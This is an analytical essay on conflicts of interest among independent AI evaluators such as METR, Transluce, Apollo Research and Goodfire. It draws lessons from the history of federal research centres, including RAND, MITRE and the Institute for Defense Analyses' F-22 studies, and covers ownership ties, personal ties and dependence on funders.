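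The office had also relied on the two affiliates' own account of the conflict, which understated the problem. In *Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.; Foundation Health Federal Services, Inc* (1995), GAO recommended canceling the winner's contract and paying the protesters' costs.

### MITRE and Mitretek

MITRE began in 1958 as a nonprofit because the Air Force did not want to give a company the job of putting its air defense system into operation. No manufacturer owned MITRE, but it had built up other business, and the Defense Department worried that this might affect MITRE's advice.

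The department had changed its mind about such work more than once. In the early 1970s it encouraged its research centers to find other clients, but in 1976 a departmental report recommended that the systems engineering centers stick to defense work and that MITRE move everything else into a separate organization. In the mid-1990s MITRE proposed creating an affiliate for its commercial and other outside business. The department rejected the proposal, so MITRE's board decided to divide the corporation.

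The new company, Mitretek, began in 1996. According to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), it had its own trustees and officers, and neither it nor MITRE could give the other subcontracts. The ban was meant to keep MITRE's defense staff, and what they had learned from defense work, out of the new business.

MITRE's split went further than federal rules required. Gallo notes that the ban on competing with private companies for federal research contracts does not bind a center's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. RAND may therefore compete for work that its center, Project Air Force, may not. In 1996 seven of the eight organizations that ran the Defense Department's centers did some outside work. Outside work made up about 32% of RAND's total effort, compared with 11% of MITRE's before the split.

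As with Ramo-Wooldridge and Thompson Products, the restriction covers the adviser but not its parent. This is probably less dangerous when the parent is a university or a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and usually makes no weapons. But a nonprofit parent still wants revenue, and by 1996 the Defense Department had begun to limit the work that parent organizations could take on. RAND, a study center, may also deserve more lenient treatment than MITRE, a systems engineering organization. The Bell Report concluded that study centers could serve several clients effectively, while systems engineering organizations were valuable mainly when they served only one.

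### What separation costs, and the contractors' objection

RAND, Aerospace and Mitretek were all formed to separate an adviser from anyone who sells what it judges or might profit from what it learns. RAND and Aerospace were advisers split off from sellers, while Mitretek took over MITRE's outside business so that MITRE could remain an adviser.

Separation has drawbacks. The government has to pay for a new organization and sometimes, as with Aerospace, advance it millions of dollars before it has any staff. The adviser loses other sources of income. The 1976 report found that centers without outside work had suffered in efficiency and morale as defense research budgets fell. An adviser that never builds anything may also lose touch with the technology. Because builders know things that others don't, federal rules let a company that has developed new equipment write the specifications for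 it and then supply it.

Contractors raise the more basic objection that separation may no longer be necessary. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of companies that sell technical and advisory services to the government, argued in the 1990s that private firms could do many of the tasks the Defense Department gave its centers. It said that industry and the department had already used contract terms successfully to control conflicts of interest. The council believed the department kept relying on its centers because it had not properly considered what companies could do.

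The council's members wanted the work, but some government findings supported them. In 1971 a Defense Department report conceded that it was "pointless to say" that nobody else could do what the systems engineering centers did. In 1993 the department's inspector general found that agencies renewed their agreements with the centers without surveying the market for alternatives or inviting companies to express interest. The department later asked the agencies to identify work that their centers didn't need to do, but the officials GAO interviewed had found little or none.

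The department replied that certain tasks need a long relationship, access to sensitive data and unusual freedom from conflicts of interest. Its advisers estimated that these tasks made up about 3.4% of its research, development and analytic work. GAO was not convinced that anyone could identify them reliably, since the department presumably wants objectivity in all its research, and it is hard to show that a given task needs more than usual.

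The council was probably right about competence and too confident about contract terms. A promise not to sell a particular system works well against biased ground rules, because anyone can check who wins the next contract. It works less well against impaired objectivity, because outsiders may never detect a slanted judgment. This suggests requiring full separation only for advisers whose judgments others cannot easily check.

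### Evaluators with products to sell

Much AI evaluation is of this kind, because outsiders can't see the models and documents the evaluators rely on. METR and Transluce are unpaid nonprofits, so they are already close to the position RAND reached in 1948. The harder cases are the two embedded evaluators that are companies.

Apollo Research is judging OpenAI's monitoring while developing its own monitoring product. This could bias Apollo in either direction. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring is weak would help advertise Apollo's product, but OpenAI is also the sort of company that might buy it, and a harsh report could lose the sale. Apollo will also see how a leading developer monitors its own agents, which would be useful in designing a product.

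Nothing suggests that Apollo has slanted its work for either reason, and the independent director on its board may help, though the other two directors can outvote that one. The submarine rule suggests a simpler solution than splitting the company. Apollo could sell its product to banks or software firms and promise not to sell it to any developer whose monitoring it judges, both during the assessment and for some time afterward. It could also promise to use what it learns at OpenAI only for the evaluation, as federal rules require of advisers who see other companies' confidential data. Apollo would still have something to gain from a bad report on OpenAI, so readers should give more weight to findings that others can reproduce.

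Goodfire's interpretability business raises a similar question, because the company has an interest in showing that its techniques work and that developers need them. That interest is a reason to compare Goodfire's results with those of evaluators who use other methods, but not a reason to exclude the company, since its expertise comes from the same work.

Goodfire has also taken investment from a developer, Anthropic, which joined its first large funding round in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Bak-Coleman, a sharp critic of the evaluators, says the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether it still holds the stake.

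If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, its position is a little like that of Thompson Products, which had invested in the adviser that directed its competitors. The stake could give Goodfire a reason to be hard on OpenAI, and OpenAI a reason to worry about its secrets. But OpenAI chose Goodfire and can presumably protect those secrets, whereas the missile manufacturers had to give the Air Force's adviser access. The public has more reason for concern, because it did not choose the evaluator and has no way to check whether a finding was too harsh or too lenient.

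Consulting can also create a conflict. An evaluator that helps a developer design its safeguards and then tests them is reviewing its own work. In a comparable example from federal rules, a contractor that helps a regulator process license applications should not also advise the applicants during that work or for a reasonable time afterward.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluation, published an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes three demands that bear on organizational conflicts. Frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models, should not own or govern an embedded evaluator. The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business"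 with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Anthropic's definition of independence bars an evaluator from holding equity in the developer. The ownership demand from the Forum's signatories addresses the reverse case, in which a developer holds equity in the evaluator. A sound rule would cover both, since either stake can give an evaluator a reason to favor one company.

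METR's work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI appear to meet all three demands. Both evaluators receive free computing resources or model access from a developer, but this is not commercial business in the ordinary sense, and there is no sign that it depends on their findings.

Apollo passes the signatories' test on other business as long as frontier developers are not significant customers for its monitoring product. The signatories don't define "significant," so an evaluator and its critics could disagree about whether a small contract counts. The federal test of whether an evaluator sells the same kind of thing it judges would be easier to apply, and stricter where it matters.

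Goodfire's case depends on what counts as owning or governing a company. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it reportedly considered doing, Goodfire would plainly have failed. A small stake without a board seat or a veto probably passes, because the signatories do not mention minority investments. According to Bak-Coleman, the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not expressly bar a competitor of the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. That is too lenient, because an evaluator that one developer controls should not be judging another. Federal rules already require safeguards when a contractor evaluates a competitor's offer.

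The demand about payment is the easiest to meet on paper. The signatories object only to rewards that depend on the findings, so an evaluator could meet it by charging a fixed fee. A developer can still reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back, without writing this into a contract. The signatories try to address this separately by asking for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

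The letter raises a mild version of the biased ground rules problem. The signatories want every frontier developer to embed several evaluation organizations, and some of them lead organizations that could get that work, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They signed in a personal capacity, and it is hard to see who else would have known enough to write the conditions. In this situation, federal rules let companies that represent their industry help write specifications and still supply the product, provided that government officials supervise and control the drafting. The signatories want conditions like theirs codified and enforced, which would give a public body the chance to provide that supervision.

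## Personal conflicts of interest

An adviser with no owner and no products to sell may still have a conflict of interest if its president owns shares. The Institute for Defense Analyses helped the Pentagon judge the military services' rival weapons. Its president from 2003 to 2006, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, owned shares in a company that made parts for the F-22 fighter and sat on its board while the institute was studying what the F-22 would cost.

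The usual remedy for a personal conflict is recusal, in which the person withdraws from the work concerned. Blair considered recusing himself but decided against it. The unusually detailed investigation that followed shows how a center with strict written rules can fail to apply them to its own leader.

### Admiral Blair and the F-22

Blair retired from the Navy in May 2002 as commander of US forces in the Pacific. That October he joined both the institute, as a senior fellow, and the board of EDO Corporation, a defense company. He became the institute's president in November 2003. EDO paid him in cash, shares and stock options, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006). The department blacked out the amounts before releasing the report, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had already reported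 in *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"* that he held 31,787 shares and stock options. EDO traded at about $26 a share in early June 2006, so his stake would have been worth roughly $830,000 if it had all been shares.

EDO made the launcher that carries and fires missiles from the F-22's internal bays. The launchers accounted for less than 3% of EDO's sales and less than 0.5% of the F-22 program. Blair also sat on the board of Tyco International, a much larger company that sold small electronic components for the plane. He testified that he had not known about Tyco's part in the program.

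The Washington Post reported Blair's ties to EDO on July 25, 2006, the day of a Senate hearing on the F-22. John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, called the situation "extremely, extremely disturbing," according to Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted*. Warner and John McCain, who chaired the subcommittee holding the hearing, already opposed the contract that the institute's latest study supported. They and Carl Levin, the full committee's senior Democrat, asked the Defense Department for an independent review.

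Blair left EDO's board at the end of July. In August he donated his shares to a charity and gave up his options, and in September he resigned from the institute.

### His part in the two studies

The first study was an independent estimate, requested by Congress, of the cost of buying the F-22 and finishing its development. The Pentagon assigned it to the institute in September 2004, and the institute delivered it in August 2005. Blair signed the order for the work, spoke at the opening meeting, and belonged to a senior review group that discussed the study's assumptions, methods and findings with the team. He recalled three meetings of a few hours each. The analysts recalled two reviews and the opening meeting, where they found his remarks "booster-ish." None of them remembered him giving any substantive advice.

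The second study, called a business case analysis, compared two ways the Air Force could buy 60 more planes, under one three-year contract or under a new contract each year. The institute found that the three-year contract would save at least $225 million. Blair signed the order for this study, as he did for all of the institute's 300 or so studies a year. He received progress reports every two weeks and read the finished study, but he did not belong to any group that reviewed it.

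The inspector general interviewed Blair and ten other witnesses, including six analysts who had worked on both studies. The inspector general concluded that Blair had broken the institute's rules by not withdrawing from everything to do with the F-22, but that this had not affected either study.

The inspector general criticized Blair more strongly over the cost estimate. Blair had an actual conflict there because he was a member of the review group and could have substantially influenced the study. His part in the second study was too small to create an actual conflict, but as president he could still influence it and should have stepped aside at the start.

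### How much the testimony can show

The testimony is good evidence that Blair gave no orders. All six analysts said that neither he nor anyone else had changed the second study or its numbers. Two other employees who had watched the cost estimate being developed also said his role was small. An institute researcher told the Senate hearing that Blair had not attended the final reviews of the second study. He also had little to gain, because the F-22 was a small part of EDO's business.

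But the analysts worked for the institute he had led, and their reputations depended on the answer. They said the savings in the published study matched their working papers. The inspector general accepted this and did not describe any recalculation by the investigators.

Analysts also cannot reliably report influence that nobody expresses. An analyst who knew that the president was a director of EDO might have chosen slightly more favorable assumptions without hearing a word from him. This could not have happened if the analysts did not know about his board seat. The investigators questioned all six analysts, but their report does not record whether the analysts knew.

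Blair's account changed. According to the Post, he said he had been heavily involved in the second study as chairman of the internal committee that approved its final form. The next day he wrote to Warner that he had played no active role in it. He later testified that he had confused the two studies when he spoke to the reporter and had misremembered his place in the review group. The analysts' recollections fit the later version, which is probably right. But he gave the earlier version before anyone had asked for an investigation, and it was less favorable to him.

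The second study also started from the first study's database and cost models, and the analysts said they could not have finished it in about four months without them. Any slant in the cost estimate could therefore have carried over into the savings figure. There is little sign of such a slant, but because of this connection, Blair could not have removed the conflict by withdrawing only from the second study.

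The investigators also found that EDO's share price did not rise after the institute released the second study. This is weak evidence that the study was unbiased, because the launchers made up so little of EDO's sales that even a badly biased study might not have moved the price.

We can therefore be fairly confident that Blair did not interfere, but less confident that the studies would have reached the same conclusions under a president with no tie to EDO. Having a separate team analyze the same data would have been a better test. According to POGO's account of the hearing, the Government Accountability Office had done an analysis that conflicted with the institute's conclusions, but analysts can disagree about savings for many reasons unrelated to anyone's shares.

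### Who decided on his recusal

The institute told employees in its handbook to avoid even the appearance of a conflict and to withdraw from any work related to their outside interests. It also generally barred regular employees from serving as directors of companies that its work might affect. The staff understood these rules well. One analyst said that at the institute, "you just don't have a financial interest in anything you do."

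Blair listed his positions at EDO and Tyco on his disclosure forms every year from 2003 to 2006. When the trustees were choosing a president, he discussed EDO with their search committee and agreed to withdraw from studies that concerned the company. He gave up a third position, on an advisory committee at the defense company Raytheon, because it overlapped too much with the institute's work. In December 2005 he withdrew from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs because EDO and a Tyco subsidiary made such equipment.

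He treated the F-22 cost estimate differently. He reasoned that the estimate was only one of the things that would determine how many planes the Air Force bought, and that the team would not be examining EDO's launcher separately. The launcher was also a small part of EDO's business. Congress had asked for the study, and he thought a president ought to make sure such important work was good.

A colleague might reasonably have accepted some of these reasons, but the rule covered any work that might affect EDO's business, with no exception for small effects. His responsibility as president was, if anything, a reason to withdraw, since it gave him influence over every study. He made the decision, in the inspector general's words, "without consulting anyone at IDA."

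The process was weak because nobody above Blair, the president, had to approve the decision. An ordinary employee with a possible conflict discussed it with a director. Officers had no director, so the handbook told them to go to the vice president for finance and administration, who was also the general counsel and presumably reported to Blair. She testified that it would have been appropriate for Blair to refer a conflict to the trustees. Each year she also summarized the trustees' disclosures for the chairman of the board and the president. Blair was also a trustee, so the summary he received included his own conflicts.

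Two conflict policies applied to Blair, one for employees and one for trustees, and he had signed a statement that he would follow the employee policy. Yet he told the Post that the institute had no conflict policy for its officers and would merely "evaluate each one as it comes," according to POGO. His answer was still a fairly accurate description of what happened in practice.

A review of written policies can miss actual conflicts of interest. The institute's agreement with the Defense Department required a "rigorous" written set of conflict rules for the whole organization, and the institute had one. The general counsel testified that the department had approved it. An official who checked only whether the policy existed and met the requirements would have passed the institute in 2005, while its president, Blair, was reviewing the F-22 estimate. To find the problem, the official would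 have had to compare the disclosure forms with the list of current studies and ask who had decided that Blair could stay on the study.

POGO asked for the policy, but the institute's human resources office declined to provide it, citing the nature of the institute's work. The inspector general found the institute's oversight insufficient but made no recommendations, noting that the institute was already strengthening its ethics program.

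### The decision to buy came first

A Pentagon budget decision was probably a greater threat to the second study's independence than Blair's shares were. In that decision, issued on December 20, 2005, the Pentagon called for buying the 60 planes under a three-year contract and told the Air Force to prepare the necessary documents. By law, such a contract had to meet six conditions, the first being that it would save a substantial amount of money.

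The Air Force would normally have made the comparison itself, but time was short and the institute had recent data on the plane, so the Pentagon ordered the study from the institute on January 26, 2006. The institute delivered it to Congress on May 15. The next day, Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne sent Congress his justification for the contract. He relied entirely on the study to show that the contract would save money.

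Wynne called the study the foundation of his case. At the July hearing he also said that the Air Force had not relied on it to commit to the contract. Both statements can be true, because the Pentagon had already chosen the contract and then needed a study to sign it. A study ordered after the sponsor has decided is a common sign of sponsor capture, in which the sponsor's wishes shape the questions or the findings. Even a complete recusal by Blair would not have changed this sequence.

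### What the AI evaluators' rules cover

AI evaluators have begun to write their own conflict rules. On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so one of the main evaluators had a leading part in setting the standard.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict policy and to disclose potential conflicts relevant to a particular evaluation. The employment question on its checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors," as quoted by Bak-Coleman.

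METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, uses a broader test. METR records any potential conflicts of the staff working on a risk assessment, and what those people contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this record would have "materially less trust in the assessment." METR promises to mitigate conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

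Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires staff, board members and closely supervised contractors to report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability. Transluce may then recuse them or subject their work to extra scrutiny. It always recuses people who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in it, from carrying out evaluations of that developer's systems. A financial interest held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent also counts.

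Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) has a shorter rule, under which Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organization being evaluated. The published rule has no exception for small interests.

| Rules | What counts as a conflict | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Defense Analyses, employees | A significant interest in, or affiliation with, a business the work may affect | The employee withdraws |
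| AEF-1 | Potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including a current job with the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator discloses it |
| METR | Anything that would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust | METR mitigates it where possible and discloses what remains |
| Transluce, minimum rule | A job with the developer or a significant financial interest in it | The person does not carry out the evaluation |
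| Apollo Research | A financial interest in the evaluated organization | The person withdraws from that evaluation |

Blair's case is a useful test of these rules. Suppose the head of an AI evaluator studying OpenAI's models were also a director of a company that sells chips to OpenAI. AEF-1's general duty to disclose might cover the directorship, but its question about employment probably would not, because the chip company is neither the developer nor one of its direct competitors.

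Transluce's minimum rule would not cover it either. The rule covers interests in frontier model developers and their affiliates, but not in their suppliers. It also applies only to people who carry out evaluations, although the duty to report extends to those who oversee them. Blair oversaw the F-22 studies and did none of the analysis. Transluce could still recuse such a person, but its policy would not require it to. The simplest correction would be to extend the rule to overseers and to interests in any company that the evaluation could substantially affect.

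METR's test would catch the chip director, and it also comes closest to describing the damage Blair did. The inspector general concluded that Blair's conflict had not changed the study's results, but senators had already lost confidence in the study. A test based on trust counts that loss of confidence as harm whether or not the findings are sound.

METR's test is difficult to apply because METR has to predict how outsiders would react. Blair made a similar judgment about his own stake and decided it was too small to matter. Fixed rules are cruder but harder to argue oneself out of, so an evaluator would do well to require automatic recusal for jobs and shares and use METR's test for everything else. The decision should be made by someone who does not report to the conflicted person, which means the board if that person is the head of the evaluator.

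### Past jobs and future ones

Bak-Coleman's first objection to AEF-1 is that its question about employment is in the present tense. A person who left a developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

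Bak-Coleman gives examples of each situation. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's risk report of early 2026, which covered OpenAI among other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that either person's judgment suffered.

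In the third and more troubling example, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The answer on the checklist was still "No," because talks are not employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR, to its credit, appears to have told its readers something that the checklist did not cover. But the team was small, so one person's judgment could affect much of the result.

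A possible future job seems a stronger reason for recusal than a past one. Someone discussing a job with a company can still gain by pleasing it. A former employee who has sold their shares has less to gain, and may know better than anyone where the company's problems are. Barring such people for four years would waste that knowledge, but disclosing their earlier jobs would take almost no effort.

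Bak-Coleman cites a middle course that two American heart associations take with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Under their rules, a panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work while others decide what the evidence shows.

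Movement between these organizations is common. Page Hedley was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, later worked for a charity that funds AI safety, and now runs Guidelight, one of the Forum's twelve member organizations. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds about the companies, and argues that the problem is the structure, not the individuals. The reply is partly right, since people who have sold their shares no longer profit when the company does well, but it doesn't address those who hope to work there again.

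### Relatives, donors and friends

Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining gaps with a hypothetical case. A man and his sister found an AI company, and their father invests in it. The man gives his sister his shares, leaves, and uses money from their father's charity to start an organization to evaluate the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these ties.

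Under Transluce's minimum rule, the sister's shares would not require recusal, because the rule covers only partners and dependents. There are practical reasons to limit which relatives a rule covers. The investigators in the Blair case did not examine his adult children's finances, partly because about 1,000 companies worked on the F-22. Blair testified that he did not know what his children owned. A stake can't influence an evaluator who doesn't know about it, so a sensible rule would cover any close relative's interest that the evaluator knows about.

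Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such a stake matters mainly because the evaluator needs the donor's money. An evaluator could easily ask its large donors about their holdings and publish the answers.

Friendship is harder to deal with. METR disclosed in one report that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies," and that it shared a research center with some of those companies' employees. Gyges praises METR's candor but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would ordinarily have a conflict, and so might an accountant whose managers had that history with the client's managers. Gyges argues that, by this standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic altogether.

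Gyges also points to ties among senior people. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked in some of its early work, used to run Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees once held senior positions at Coefficient Giving.

These ties are a good reason to ask questions, but Gyges does not show that anyone who worked on an assessment of Anthropic had lived with or dated an Anthropic employee. METR's work so far also does not read like a favor to friends, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. That is only limited reassurance, because friendship might affect what an evaluator chooses to investigate more than what it says about the evidence it finds.

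Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. A shared worldview could make evaluators too alarmed about AI, and that bias would not necessarily cancel out the bias from friendships that could make them too gentle with a company.

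A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. The Pentagon had the same difficulty with retired officers. According to Government Executive, one Senate aide thought it would be stranger for a retired four-star officer to own no stake in a big defense company than to own one. But ties that are common in a field can still be conflicts of interest. The auditors' standard is narrow enough to be practical if evaluators apply it to individuals. METR, which has about 35 employees by Gyges's account, could probably keep people with romantic or household ties to Anthropic from working on assessments of Anthropic or managing those who do.

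Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. Even if the firm knew little about AI, it could ask who lives with whom, who owns shares and who is looking for a job. It would also provide a reviewer who does not answer to the organization's head. The Institute for Defense Analyses had no such reviewer for its president's conflicts in 2004.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. In its open letter of September 2026, the Forum proposed a more promising answer to the problem of social ties. It asked companies to embed several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them report where their conclusions differ. If one team is too close to a company, another may notice what the first missed.

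Using several evaluators works only if the teams are not close to the same people. METR and Transluce are both embedded at OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. This one tie doesn't make the two organizations' findings interchangeable, but a company choosing several evaluators should include at least one whose staff have no close ties to either organization.

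## Funding dependence

An evaluator could keep everyone with a conflict of interest away from its work and still hesitate to publish an unwelcome finding, because its funders might stop paying. Funding dependence is the degree to which losing one funder would force an organization to shrink or close.

### Four variables and an invented example

The payer's share of revenue is the most obvious measure of dependence, but it also matters how quickly the payer can leave and how long the organization could then run on its reserves. Whether the payer is also the evaluated party matters too, because such a payer has a reason to leave over a bad report.

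Suppose an evaluator spends $1 million a month, takes in the same amount, and has $4 million in reserve. If it loses 32% of its income, it falls short by $320,000 a month and the reserve lasts 12.5 months. If it loses 70%, it falls short by $700,000 a month and the reserve lasts about 5.7 months. It would need a reserve of $8.75 million to last 12.5 months after the larger loss.

Employees of Anthropic supplied 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025. Federal research centers, a different kind of organization, had to get at least 70% of their funding from the government under the 1967 criteria.

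A notice period can matter more than the payer's share. If the payer providing 70% had to give a year's warning, the invented evaluator would have nearly 18 months to replace the money, longer than it would have after losing the 32% without notice. The calculation assumes that spending stays the same. A real organization would probably lay people off before the reserve ran out, saving money but losing the expertise that made it worth funding.

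### What the agreements protect and what Congress can take back

Gallo reports that under the 1967 criteria, a federal research center had to get at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency. The government also had to own or fund most of the center's facilities, so a center that lost its sponsor could lose its buildings as well as its income.

The Office of Technology Assessment listed what each operator of a Defense Department center received in fiscal 1994. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

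| Organization | Total funding | Pentagon money | Pentagon share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Defense Analyses | $108 million | $108 million | 100% |
| Center for Naval Analyses | $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
| The Aerospace Corporation | $379 million | $363 million | 96% |
| Software Engineering Institute | $33 million | $30 million | 91% |
| Lincoln Laboratory | $328 million | $275 million | 84% |
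| Logistics Management Institute | $36 million | $30 million | 83% |
| MITRE | $590 million | $450 million | 76% |
| RAND (three centers) | $108 million | $68 million | 63% |

Most of these organizations look far more dependent than any AI evaluator that publishes its figures, judging by share of revenue alone. Renewable five-year contracts lessen this dependence. Federal law also exempts the centers from the usual competition for contracts, so a sponsor rarely has a cheaper alternative, and the 1984 policy letter made the sponsor responsible for "a reasonable continuity in the level of support."

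The same sentence of the policy letter limits that promise to what is consistent with the agency's need for the center. Congress also appropriates the money one year at a time. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, less than a tenth of the Pentagon's spending on its centers came from budget lines set aside for them. The rest came from the budgets of the programs the centers worked on. A five-year agreement therefore makes it easy for an agency to buy a center's work but does not oblige every program office to keep buying it. The office that pays for a study may also want a certain answer.

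Congress also limits how much the Defense Department can use the centers. In the 1990s it capped the department's annual spending on them at a level below demand. It now caps staff years of technical effort, the total time the centers' professional staff may spend on the department's work, which in effect limits spending too. The department divides this time among its centers, and Gallo cites a 2016 advisory board that could not tell how rigorously it did so. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office in 2018 that demand was well above the limit and that some work had to wait for later years.

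When the ceiling keeps supply below demand, a center that loses one program office's business can fill the time with another's, so it has less to fear from a single angry manager. But the ceiling also gives the officials who divide the allowance more power over every center, and it prevents a center from building up its defense business as protection against a bad year.

The centers make no profit, so building reserves is harder for them than for a company. Some have charged the government a fee on top of their costs, which pays for capital and a small amount of research they choose themselves. Critics said such fees were out of place at a nonprofit, and Congress limited their use. But the fees help centers stay independent, because a center with no savings has to keep its sponsor happy every year.

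### RAND's search for other clients

At first, the Air Force was almost RAND's only client. In the early 1960s, RAND also took on work for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Robert McNamara was overruling the military services on weapons and budgets. Some in the Air Force resented paying for an organization that was also helping him. Herman Kahn, who left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, made the opposite complaint, telling interviewers that RAND was becoming a captive of its client.

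RAND's methods helped it find civilian work. One of its departments had developed a planning and budgeting system for the Pentagon, and in August 1965 President Johnson ordered the whole federal government to use it. Civilian agencies then needed people who understood this kind of analysis. In 1968 RAND began studying police, fire protection, housing and health for New York City, and in 1969 it and the city set up the New York City-Rand Institute.

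The institute closed in 1975, when the city was close to bankruptcy. RAND had reduced its reliance on the Air Force partly by taking on a client with much weaker finances, and a new client protects an organization only if the client can keep paying.

Over the longer term, diversification left RAND with enough sponsors that no single service could threaten its survival. By fiscal 1994 the Air Force's center brought in $24 million of RAND's $108 million, or 22%. An Army center brought in $20 million and a center for the Secretary of Defense's office another $24 million. Because all three sponsors belonged to the Defense Department, a decision at the top of the department could still threaten RAND's survival.

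RAND took about thirty years to diversify its funding, and it had advantages that few evaluators have. Its methods were useful for many subjects, whereas a systems engineering center that specializes in one agency's satellites has less to sell to a city government. The federal rules also left the parent corporation free to seek other work.

### How JASON and MITRE lost contracts

JASON is a group of academic scientists who have advised the government since 1960, mainly through summer studies. It is not an FFRDC, and its members choose new members. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted to add members it had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended JASON's funding.

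DARPA was one of JASON's main sponsors, and other agencies paid the group through it, so losing DARPA's sponsorship put nearly all of JASON's income at risk. After negotiations, the office of the director of defense research and engineering, which ranked above DARPA, took over the support. JASON kept its right to choose its members.

An evaluator that counts its clients could overlook its dependence on a single funding channel. JASON, for example, had several clients but relied on one contract. An AI evaluator with hundreds of donors would be in the same position if they all gave through one fund.

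JASON could refuse partly because most of its members had university salaries. They risked losing a summer's work, whereas the full-time staff of an evaluator would lose their jobs. JASON was also lucky that another office wanted its advice. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped the contract again, and that time the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency stepped in to sponsor it.

A research organization can lose government funding for reasons unrelated to its findings. In spring 2025, MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 employees in Virginia, out of a workforce of more than 9,000. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had canceled some of MITRE's contracts. There is no sign that the cuts were a punishment for unwelcome advice.

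MITRE still operated six federal research centers in 2026, so it had kept its status despite losing work. The long relationships that the regulation encourages made little difference to the people laid off. The cuts may also have unintentionally affected the advice of those who stayed, because an analyst who has just watched colleagues leave may be slower to tell an agency that its favorite program is a mistake.

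### Who pays the AI evaluators

AI evaluators have no equivalent of a five-year sponsoring agreement, and most of those discussed here rely mainly on gifts. Companies sometimes pay outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had in some cases paid private consultants for their work, but that the payment did not depend on their findings.

Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations if both it and the developer disclose the payment, but as of November 3, 2026, it had not done a paid evaluation.

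The donors work for companies that Transluce evaluates, but their interests can differ from their employers'. An Anthropic engineer who gives to Transluce may want it to be tough on Anthropic, and an unrestricted gift doesn't let the donor choose the questions. Transluce also refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control. But much of the donors' wealth is probably in their employers' shares, and they can stop giving at any time without explanation.

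The number of donors also matters, and Transluce doesn't publish it. Thirty donors who decide independently are unlikely to all stop giving at once, but two friends might. Even thirty donors would all have less to give if Anthropic's shares collapsed.

Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, has received about five times as much money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, as from OpenAI's own employees. This could make Transluce harder on OpenAI and gentler on Anthropic, though there is no evidence that it has done either. Transluce promises to disclose with each set of findings whether it has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

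Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave, so the 38% also excludes former employees who kept large blocks of shares and investors who never worked at the company. The share of revenue from people with money in AI companies could therefore be higher.

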